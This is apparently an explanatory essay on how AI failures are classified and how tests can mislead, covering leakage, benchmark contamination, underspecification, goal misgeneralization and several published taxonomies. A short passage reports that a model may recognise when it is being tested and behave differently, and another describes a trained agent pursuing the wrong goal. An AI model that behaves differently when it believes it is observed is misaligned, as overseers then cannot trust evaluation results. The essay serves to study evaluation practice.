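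The same event can also be classified differently depending on whether we consider the whole system or one part of it. Skoglund and colleagues studied a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery, and tested its robustness by feeding it disturbed sensor readings. A broken sensor is a malfunction of the car but only a change in the model's inputs.

These boundaries may move. ISO lists ISO 21448 as "to be revised", and ISO/PAS 8800 reached the same stage in February 2026.

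### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such inputs exploit patterns that are useful for prediction but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input.

In one experiment, researchers took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly until a trained model assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures alone. To a person, about nine in ten labels were wrong, yet the new model correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs, where guessing would score 10%. It must have learned from the alterations, so the alterations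 that made a dog count as a "cat" contained patterns also found in photographs of real cats.

The journal *Distill* published a set of comments that year, including Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one model but not others. A new model trained on these examples learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, but replied that their thesis required only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns.

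Neither side used "bug" to mean a coding error. If a model relies on fragile but useful patterns, training met its objective, and the fault lies in the objective and the dataset, which did not exclude patterns people would reject. That is a design failure, provided that the specification called for resistance to attack. Nakkiran's examples are more like the badly made starter motor, since another training run from the same recipe might not share the weakness. In 2023, Freiesleben and Grote described the view of Ilyas and colleagues as dominant. They added that legitimate patterns are extremely hard to separate from the others, and that defences may make a model worse on ordinary inputs because they leave it fewer patterns to use. A designer might reasonably forgo such defences for a system that nobody has a reason to attack.

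In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In small models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness reduced superposition. Robustness training also reduced superposition in a larger image network. If they are right, some of the weakness comes from fitting many features into a limited network, which is again a consequence of the plan.

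Hornischer proves a limit that applies regardless of the mechanism. Suppose a specification requires that whenever a model classifies a picture as a 2, it also classifies every realistic picture within a fixed distance ε of it as a 2.

1. Take one picture that the model reads as a 2 and another that it does not.
2. Assume that one can change the first gradually into the second while every picture on the way stays realistic.
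3. Divide the change into steps shorter than ε.
4. The model reads the first picture as a 2, so by the specification it must also read the next one as a 2, and the one after that.
5. It must therefore read the last picture as a 2, which contradicts the starting point.

A model can keep a fixed safety margin around every realistic input only if it reads every realistic picture as a 2, or none of them. (Hornischer's main theorem relies on four general principles instead of the assumption of gradual change.) So lacking such a margin is not a sign of bad design. But this does not excuse a model that mistakes a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed limit sign. The proof requires only that there be a borderline picture somewhere, such as a scrawl halfway between a 2 and a 3, and the stop sign with the sticker is not halfway to a speed limit sign. Hornischer thinks a margin that varies with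 the input is too weak a requirement, and regards a probabilistic one as a promising start.

### Goal misgeneralization

A system can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program still handled the obstacles well but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

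After the change, the program could still get past obstacles but could no longer collect coins, so it can be called "not robust" only once someone has specified that its goal was to collect the coin. This is also a design failure, because the choice of training levels was part of the plan. The reward was correct, since it was given for collecting the coin and not for reaching the end, but the training levels gave the program no way to tell the two apart. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels.

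*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the training objective, which is usually to maximise the average score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and a program that always runs to the end scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this program. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score in a level. The program's largest regret is 1, the highest possible, so training that comes close to the minimum would rule it out.

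The face-matching case has the same weakness. The company's model ranks above one that is wrong on 3% of both groups when the objective is average error, but would rank below it if the objective were error on the worse-served group. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average performance, and impossible when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than ordinary training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy the theory predicts.

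## How a test can mislead

To show that its model meets a contract or is robust, a company usually tests the model on some cases and infers how it will do on others. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers criticising such tests and divided the problems into two groups. A test lacks internal validity if its score is wrong even for the kind of data it used. It lacks external validity if the score is right for those data but does not carry over to the job the test is supposed to represent.

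This divides the gap between test data and intended conditions once more. If "source" means all the cases from which the company drew its test, then

$$R_{\text{intended}}-R_{\text{test}}=(R_{\text{intended}}-R_{\text{source}})+(R_{\text{source}}-R_{\text{test}})$$

The first bracket concerns external validity and the second concerns internal validity. If the second is large, the company does not know the true error rate, so it cannot verify its model against the contract. If only the first is large, verification may be sound while validation fails.

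### Unrepresentative cases, and too few of them

Suppose a skin-cancer detector catches 90% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin. In the company's test, 95% of the cancers are on light skin, but in the clinics that buy the detector only 60% are. The shares of cancers caught in the test and in use are

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.60=0.885\qquad 0.60\times0.90+0.40\times0.60=0.78$$

The detector scores 88.5% in the test and 78% in use. The test score is correct for the cases tested, so the whole drop of 10.5 percentage points comes from the different mix of patients.

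Whether the company could have noticed depends on how many dark-skin cancers it had. Suppose there were 50 among 1,000 cancers, and the detector caught 30 of them. When a model gets a share *p* of *n* cases right, an approximate 95% interval for its true rate is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives roughly 46% to 74% for dark skin and 88% to 92% for light skin. The intervals are far apart, so the company had strong evidence of the problem but obscured it by averaging the results. It could also have predicted the result in use by weighting the two rates by the clinics' mix of patients, which gives 78%, with an interval of about 72% to 84%. The face-matching company was in the same position, since 10 wrong answers on 50 women put the error rate for women between 9% and 31%.

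With only 10 dark-skin cancers, of which the detector caught 6, the same formula gives about 30% to 90%. The formula is rough for so few cases, but the interval reaches the rate for light skin, so the test would have given little evidence that the detector does worse on dark skin. Luck could also have hidden the problem completely. A detector that catches 60% of dark-skin cancers in the long run will catch at least 8 out of 10 in about one test in six, but at least 40 out of 50 in only about two tests in a thousand.

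The company would need about 370 cancers on dark skin to estimate the rate for that group to within 5 percentage points. If it kept its 95:5 mix, the test would need 7,400 cancers in all. Collecting extra dark-skin cases and correcting for the mix afterwards would be far cheaper.

Bajaj calls an unnoticed failure an "incidental" case of evaluation blindness if an available measurement would have exposed it but nobody used that measurement, and a "structural" case if no available measurement could have exposed it. With 50 dark-skin cancers, the blindness is incidental, because sorting the results by skin type takes almost no work. With 10, it is closer to structural until somebody collects more photographs.

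A test can mislead when it includes too few examples of some cases. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Only 109 of their test images, less than 3%, showed skin type V, the second darkest on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers considered this too few to tell reliably how much different versions of the model varied on such skin.

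A test can also be unrepresentative because it leaves out hard cases. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study on predicting autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. This can happen by accident. The software behind *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on puzzles written by people, cuts off any answer that takes longer than 600 seconds, and models run out of time on the puzzles that are hardest for them. Suppose a model times out on 20 puzzles out of 100 and solves 56 of the other 80. Its score is 70% if the testers drop the unfinished puzzles and 56% if they count them as wrong.

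A test can also mislead when its results don't hold in other places. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that did not generalize to X-rays from another hospital, because hospitals produce images in subtly different ways. Epic's sepsis warning system raises a similar concern about results from one group of hospitals.

### Leakage

Leakage usually means that a model benefits during testing from information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types, all of which could affect the skin-cancer detector.

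| Type of leakage | How it could affect the skin-cancer detector |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The company tests the detector on its training photographs |
| Preparing all the data together | It copies the rare dark-skin cancers several times and only then divides the photographs into training and test data |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | It keeps the skin measurements that best match the diagnoses, including those in the test data |
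| Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | The photographs show ink that a surgeon drew around suspected cancers |
| Data from the future | It trains on photographs from 2025 and tests on older ones |
| Related cases | One photograph of a patient is in the training data and another in the test data |
| Sampling bias | The test data contain too few dark-skin cancers |

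Copying rare cases is a common way to stop a model from ignoring them, and it is harmless if done after the data are divided into training and test sets. But if a researcher makes ten copies of each rare case and then sets aside a random fifth of the data for the test, about 89% of the rare cases will have copies in both sets, and a model can score well on those cases by memorizing them. *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, cites a review that found leakage in 21 of 24 papers on predicting premature birth.

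Using all the data to choose a model's inputs is a harder mistake to spot. If there are thousands of candidate measurements and only a hundred patients, some measurements will match the diagnoses by chance. A researcher who picks the best matches before dividing the data into training and test sets picks measurements that also happen to match in the test set. The model then does well in the test even if none of the measurements is related to the disease.

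An illegitimate input can make a task trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Liao and colleagues describe X-ray models that were supposed to find collapsed lungs. Most of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for it, so the models learned to look for the drain. Patients who haven't been treated yet need such a model most, and they have no drain. After researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups of cases.

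Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 17 scientific fields, where it affected 294 papers. By May 2024, their running online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals do not measure how common leakage is, since the papers are not a random sample. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only a paper's text, not its code.

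*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an account of Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil-war prediction, reports errors in four of the twelve papers that shared complete code and data. These were the only four that claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four errors were leakage, and nobody could have found them from the text alone. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) explain in a preprint of their article that, in one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

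They group the last three types in the table as tests that do not draw on the population the claim is about. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but include it because, like leakage, it comes from spurious correlations and leads people to overestimate performance. This uses the word "leakage" too broadly. Nothing leaks if a test contains too few cancers on dark skin, and the remedy is a better sample rather than stricter separation of the data. Liao and colleagues treat leaked labels and duplicates as internal problems and under-represented groups as an external one, which fits the remedies better.

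Kapoor and Narayanan, however, usefully distinguish a biased test from a model that fails to generalise. The test is biased if the claim covers a population that the test data do not represent. The problem is a failure to generalise if somebody applies a correct result about one population to a different one. As with the face-matching contract, the classification depends on how the claim is worded. The skin-cancer test is biased if the company claims its detector works for every patient, but much closer to sound if the claim covers only light skin.

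Leakage is a current problem for language models, which learn from vast amounts of text that may include published tests and their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash, it found leaks of 96.3% of the examples in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 80.1% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%. It found no leaks from MATH-500, another mathematics test, in any of the four models. A HumanEval score is therefore much weaker evidence for ERNIE-5.5-Flash than for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, these percentages do not measure how many points a model gained from the leaks.

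Heavy use of a test does not always cause leakage. Researchers have chosen between models on the same popular test sets for years, which should gradually favour models that happen to suit those examples. Liao and colleagues report that studies of several such sets, and of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, found surprisingly little of this effect, though mostly for classification tasks.

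### Wrong measures and wrong labels

Even with good cases, a test can measure the wrong thing. If 1% of the moles that a clinic photographs are cancerous, a program that never reports cancer is right 99% of the time. The share of cancers caught is a better measure, but a program that reports cancer for every mole scores 100% on it, so the company has to count false alarms as well.

Liao and colleagues give a real example from a test in which models answer questions about pictures. A model that answers yes to every question beginning "Do you see a..." is right 87% of the time, so a high score on those questions is no evidence that a model can see anything.

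The way a measure is set up can change a score by more than the differences it is meant to detect. Machine translation researchers often use BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human one. According to Liao and colleagues, different settings, such as whether to convert the text to lower case, can change the score by as much as 1.8 points. On one leaderboard, the two best systems were 0.14 points apart.

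A measure can also stay constant while something else goes wrong. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy held steady at 86% to 88% over five periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Whether this is a failure depends on the job. It would hardly matter for a tool that looks up account balances, but it would for one that suggests story titles. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites another study, in which models with extra training to follow instructions were right more often than those without it, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. A user cannot judge from a single correctness score whether the extra training is an improvement.

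A test can also mislead if its labels, the answers that testers treat as correct, are wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve language models on 3,076 medical questions, 107 of which all twelve got wrong. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the labels for those 107 questions and flagged 65 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. But removing all 125 flagged questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

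How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A hospital that wants the best of the twelve models can use the ranking. A hospital that requires a minimum score could reject a model that made no mistakes, because a model that correctly disagreed with the official answer on all 65 questions would lose 2.1 points. Even if it got every other question right, it would score 97.9% and miss a 98% minimum.

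Open-ended answers usually have no fixed key, so a person or another model has to grade them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* treats this grading as a separate measurement with its own errors. People disagree, and a model acting as judge may favour longer answers or ones it wrote itself. The choice of judge does not always have a large effect. In *Puzzling-Bench*, it changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points, while the choice of reference answer changed the stronger models' scores by up to 2.8.

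### A test setup unlike the released system

A language model takes a test through software, often called a harness, that gives it the task, carries out its actions and may keep notes for it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for its model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this run used a special adapter that rival developers could not use, and that the score was 62.7% with the standard harness. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

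Both scores can be correct, because they measure two different systems that share a model. A customer should use the higher score to predict performance if the product includes the adapter, and the lower score if they connect the model to plain software of their own. The test misleads only if a company quotes one system's score while selling the other.

Much smaller differences can have the same effect. Liao and colleagues mention that of four widely used image libraries, only one shrank a picture of a circle without adding false patterns. Suppose the skin-cancer company shrinks its test photographs with one library and ships the detector with another. The detector will then receive different pixels for the same photograph in a clinic than it did in the test. This would be an implementation failure if the plan specified one library throughout, and a design failure if nobody thought to specify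 a library.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it than in use, which makes the result less representative. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Equal scores, different models

A test can avoid all these flaws and still be little help in choosing between models. Suppose that in the clinics that supplied the company's photographs, almost every cancer has both an irregular border and an unusual colour. One training run produces a model that relies mostly on the border, and another produces one that relies mostly on colour. The two models get the same score on new photographs from the same clinics. Then a clinic buys a camera that distorts colours, and only the model that relies on colour fails.

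D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the developers kept out of training. If *P* is that source and *Q* the conditions in use, two such models satisfy

$$R_P(f_1)\approx R_P(f_2)\quad\text{but possibly}\quad R_Q(f_1)\neq R_Q(f_2)$$

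To find out how common this is, the researchers trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Fifty image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The models that did slightly better on the ordinary photographs were not reliably better on the altered ones, so the usual practice of releasing the model with the best test score would not have helped.

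Ten models for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease from the Thai field study, showed the same pattern. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and chance was an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models were similarly well calibrated for the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed for the new camera.

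The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Sampling noise could explain the variation among ten versions of the skin model on three of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues checked. It was a less likely explanation for the fourth, type IV (*p* = 0.03), but one such result out of four is weak evidence, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the fifty classifiers varied only about twice as much as on the ordinary test. Underspecification can be large or small, so a developer has to measure it for the conditions that matter.

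If a misleading clue improves performance on the available data, as the chest drains did, any training procedure that selects for performance will tend to produce models that use it, and they will all share the fault. With underspecification, a model can do equally well on the data with the bad clue or the good one, and which it uses is partly luck. This supports the comparison of training with manufacture, since one model can turn out worse than its recipe usually produces. Underspecification is also the more hopeful problem, because a model that behaves well in use may do just as well on the test as one that doesn't, and the developers only need a way to recognise it.

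D'Amour and colleagues propose stress tests. Developers can break down the results by group, try the model on data that differ in a known way, such as images from another camera, or change a feature of the input that should not affect the answer and check whether it does. Someone has to decide which groups and changes matter, because a held-out test cannot show this.

Is it bad testing to release a model after only an ordinary test? If the clinics' cameras were among the intended conditions, the test should have included them, and it was unrepresentative however carefully the company ran it. If the camera came onto the market two years later, the test was sound by ordinary standards, and "lack of robustness" is a fair description of the model. (Whether a bad test causes a failure or merely fails to prevent one is a separate matter.)

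### Right once or right every time

Most tests give a model one attempt at each question, so a high score can hide errors that come and go. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test for such errors in November 2026. It has 544 elementary questions with text and images, covering 20 basic abilities. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test is meant to measure whether a model gets such questions, and slight variations on them, right every time.

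*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

The size of the drop depends on how the errors are spread. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it would score 97% by either measure. If it had an independent 3% chance of failing at every attempt, it would get five attempts in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). In the actual results, the best models fail on 2% to 4% of questions at any one attempt but fail at least sometimes on about 14%. A developer who tried each question once and fixed the failures would therefore miss most of the questions that the model answers unreliably.

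The test's developers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so they are harder for models than a random sample of simple questions would be. These figures therefore can't be used to predict how often people will get wrong answers in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who only works with text would probably see fewer.

Models can also rank differently on performance than on reliability. *SO-Arena* (2026) compared 18 models on both. Its reliability measure includes whether a model keeps its answer when only the order of the options changes. The two most reliable models came eighth and sixth in performance. A single-try performance score may be enough for a person who asks one question and can check the answer. A clinic that runs the same detector on thousands of patients a year needs to know how often the detector's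 answer would change if a nurse took the photograph again.

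## Where published schemes place a badly tested system

Published schemes for classifying AI failures differ on where they place a model that passed a misleading test and then failed in use, and some have two headings that fit equally well. The made-up face-matching model, which its developers trained and tested mostly on men, is a convenient example to classify under each scheme.

### Two headings that both fit

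Raji and colleagues started from a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was supposed to be AI or driven by data, and in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They divided the cases among themselves, tagged each with an element or cause of the failure, and merged the tags in meetings until they had four groups:

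- Impossible tasks are jobs that no AI system could do, such as inferring from a face whether somebody is a criminal.
- Engineering failures include design failures, implementation failures and missing safety features, such as a smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand.
- Post-deployment failures include robustness issues, attacks and unanticipated interactions. The Las Vegas police, for example, ran almost half of one year's face searches on unsuitable photographs.
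- Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a system can do.

Bad testing appears in three of the four groups. Under implementation failures, Raji and colleagues include cases where developers did not properly implement a testing framework. They cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading AI with clinicians. At least half of those studies used four experts or fewer, and over 90% did not give full access to their data and code. They also cite the Epic sepsis model. Under robustness issues, they describe a model developed in one context "without strong evaluation methods for external validity" that then performs poorly in conditions outside that context. Under communication failures, they mention Microsoft's 2018 claim that its Chinese-to-English translations were as accurate as human ones. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold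 for whole documents or when they compared the system with expert translators.

The face-matching model fits the descriptions of both implementation and robustness failures. If the company advertised its 2.9% error rate as a forecast for police work, it also fits the description of a communication failure. But "implementation failure" is a poor label for the company's test unless the test plan called for more women and an employee failed to collect their photographs. If the plan never mentioned women, the test was a design failure. Raji and colleagues' engineering group covers this kind of failure, because they count "setting up evaluation criteria" among engineers' choices.

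Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, separate bad testing from changing conditions. They worked at Microsoft and Harvard and took their examples mostly from research papers. They revised the scheme after trying it out with teams at Microsoft and 23 outside partners. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones. Two of the unintentional failures matter here:

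- A "distributional shift" occurs when developers test a system in one kind of environment and it cannot adapt to changes in other kinds.
- "Incomplete testing" occurs when developers do not test a system in the realistic conditions in which it is meant to operate.

The definitions differ mainly in the words "meant to". A shift can be to any environment, while incomplete testing concerns only the conditions the system was meant for. If the police used a model built for custody photographs on blurred street footage, against the company's advice, that would be a shift without incomplete testing. But if a system fails in intended conditions that its developers didn't test, both entries apply. The face-matching model is such a case if the company knew the police would search for women.

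The examples distinguish distributional shift from incomplete testing better than the definitions do. For distributional shift, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two programs to reach a goal without touching lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly for the test, the programs no longer avoided it. The test was good because it exposed this weakness. For incomplete testing, they cite the complaint that researchers worry about attackers subtly altering stop signs but forget the more likely case of the wind knocking one down. Distributional shift is thus a weakness of the model, while incomplete testing is a weakness of the test, and a system can have either or both.

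A coding error has no obvious place among the unintentional failures, which Siva Kumar and colleagues define as cases in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The averaged ratio in the TRL library was not formally correct, because the code departed from its formula. Anyone using this scheme to choose between an engineering error and a lack of robustness would therefore find most engineering errors missing from it.

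### Everything under robustness

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) is a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It uses only three categories of failure, which it credits to a safety team at DeepMind. In a failure of robustness, a system malfunctions because it receives abnormal or unexpected inputs. In a failure of specification, the system works toward a goal subtly different from the one its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system during operation. The brief illustrates the categories with fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents.

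Arnold and Toner present a scenario about a skin cancer app as a failure of robustness. The smartphone app, which looks for early signs of the disease, is highly accurate in the developer's field tests, and millions of Americans download it. A few years later, researchers notice thousands of additional late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of deaths. An inquiry finds that the developer trained and field-tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe.

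But a photograph of dark skin is a normal and expected input to an app for the American public. It is unusual only compared with the northern European data. If we compare the photographs with those data, we label the failure one of robustness, but if we compare the data with the app's users, we conclude that the developer tested the app badly. The second comparison is more useful here because the developer could have made it before release.

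Another of their robustness scenarios has the same problem. A company equips driverless taxis to brake for human faces, and its engineers test this by stepping in front of speeding taxis, which stop. On city streets, the taxis also brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements, leading to thousands of collisions. The engineers had tested whether the taxis would stop for people, but not whether they would also stop for other things. Classifying this as a robustness failure draws attention to the strange advertisement rather than the incomplete test.

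Arnold and Toner define "assurance" in terms of monitoring and control in operation, not testing before release, although they discuss testing in the same part of the brief. They note that nobody can test a modern AI system exhaustively, and that checking a sample of decisions can show that a system behaves acceptably on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases. CSET's companion overview of AI safety defines assurance slightly differently, as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, which is not testing before release either.

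One of the assurance scenarios shows that the scheme has no heading for a missing trial run. Software that distributes ambulances among New York's hospitals works well in November and December, but when the new year begins, it starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but trust the software and do not intervene. The scenario does not explain why the software behaves this way, but a trial run with the clock set to 1 January might have revealed the problem. Under the scheme, this is a failure of assurance because the dispatchers did not intervene.

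### Evaluation as a class of its own

Bajaj gives bad testing its own heading. The scheme has six classes, each tied to a layer of the system, so that a company can send a failure to the team that owns the layer. The classes are model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. An evaluation failure is one in which the tests or monitoring that should reveal other failures are themselves missing or broken. It comes in four forms:

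- The measure no longer reflects what users want.
- The test data overlap with other data in a way that spoils the test.
- The questions in the test do not resemble those that users ask.
- A single accuracy figure hides failures that appear only at scale.

The face-matching company's test is an example of the third form. Two entries in Bajaj's other classes sound similar but fit less well. The model drift class includes a shift in the inputs that a system receives in use, and the operations class includes the lack of any test of such changes before release. The police searched for women from the start, so their searches did not shift, and the company did run a test before release. These facts let a reader settle on "evaluation failure", whereas knowing only that the model did worse in use than in the test would not rule out drift.

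The evidence for this part of the scheme is thin. Bajaj collected 50 incidents, 36 from public records such as court documents and 14 that were composites of anonymised company failures. Only five were evaluation failures. Bajaj thinks this is a large undercount, because a broken test triggers no alert and court documents do not list it as the cause. That is plausible, but it also means the records cannot show how common such failures are. All six operational failures were composites, so no public case supports the entry for a missing test before release.

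Bajaj also records whether monitoring detected each incident at once, later or not at all. This partly duplicates the evaluation class, which Bajaj defines by broken measurement. All five evaluation failures were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a review or a complaint, but this result follows largely from the definition.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, avoid the duplication. They studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. They sort failures into five categories, according to the boundary between components where each failure starts: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration (the coordination of the components) and integration. Some failures pass every automatic check. Paul and Nandy treat this as a pattern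 that can occur in any of the five categories rather than as a sixth category, and they found it in 51% of incidents.

In one of their examples, rebuilding a search index changed how the system measured the similarity between documents, and the search tool began to return many irrelevant ones. Answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for eleven days because every check passed. Someone using Paul and Nandy's scheme can record the retrieval fault and, separately, the fact that the checks missed it. Someone using Bajaj's classes has to choose between integration, where the fault was, and evaluation, where the checks were inadequate. Recording the two facts separately is better, because any kind of fault can get past a bad test.

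### No heading for testing before release

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents by how the use of AI led to harm. Hoffmann developed the scheme from a close study of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then checked it on a random set of 200. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where people use it.

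Hoffmann defines an AI failure as any case in which a system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output. This broad class includes at least eleven wrongful arrests that followed faulty face recognition. It also includes an algorithm in Arkansas that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the people in a programme for disabled residents, because of errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hoffmann gives both cases the same label, although the Arkansas errors sound like an engineering mistake and many people would say that a face recognition system that fails on certain groups lacks robustness.

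Hoffmann argues that if an AI system fails when people use it as its developers instructed, then existing methods of evaluation and risk management are not good enough, developers and deployers did not apply them sufficiently, or both. Hoffmann does not turn this useful distinction into categories. A developer who used the best available methods and still missed a fault may have met a field-intrinsic fault, which is inherently hard to find before release even with good testing, while a developer who neglected those methods tested badly. The face-matching company belongs in the second group, because it only had to calculate the error rates for men and women separately to find the fault.

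Hoffmann also differs from Raji and colleagues in classifying the voice recognition system that ETS used to look for cheats in English tests. Raji and colleagues consider it a design failure. Hoffmann files it under human oversight, because two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they went along with the software even though the huge number of people it flagged should have made them doubt it. The two labels are compatible, since Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once. Neither mentions that ETS could have tried the software on recordings of candidates it knew to be honest and counted the false alarms.

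A taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 has a category called "task verification", which sounds like an obvious place for bad testing. It covers multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task. Cemri and colleagues based it on more than 1,600 annotated records of such systems at work and found 14 kinds of failure, according to Paul and Nandy. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the three kinds that come under task verification, with their shares of all failures:

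- An agent stops before the task is complete (6.2%).
- An agent does not check its output, or checks only part of it (8.2%).
- An agent checks its output and wrongly approves it (9.1%).

All three failures concern checks that agents make while working for a user, not tests that developers run before release. Developers who test such a system thoroughly may find these failures and fix them.

Schemes from AI safety research also tend to neglect testing. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied a well-known list of safety problems from 2016 to real cases. They concluded that discussions of AI safety often neglect ordinary engineering work, including validation. In one of their cases, the test itself was dangerous, which is a different problem from a test that gives a misleading score. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona,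 during a test drive. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road, but Uber was testing on public roads partly to find such weaknesses. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". For instance, managers could review how the test drivers behaved but rarely did.

### Why the headings overlap

| Scheme | What the headings sort by | Nearest heading for a bad test before release | Where the face-matching model goes |
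|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | The decision that led to the failure, or the stage at which it appeared | Implementation failure, robustness issue or communication failure | Design failure because of its training data, and robustness issue |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Whether there was an attacker, and then the type of weakness | Incomplete testing | Incomplete testing and distributional shift |
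| Arnold and Toner | Unexpected inputs, wrong goals or poor control | None | Robustness failure |
| Bajaj | The layer of the system | Evaluation failure | Evaluation failure |
| Hoffmann | How the use of AI led to harm | None, though bad testing can help to explain any AI failure | AI failure, and failure of human oversight if an officer accepts a wrong match |
| Paul and Nandy | The boundary between components where the failure started | None | Nowhere, because they cover only systems with several AI components |
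| Cemri and colleagues | The stage of the agents' work | None | Nowhere, because it is not a system of several agents |

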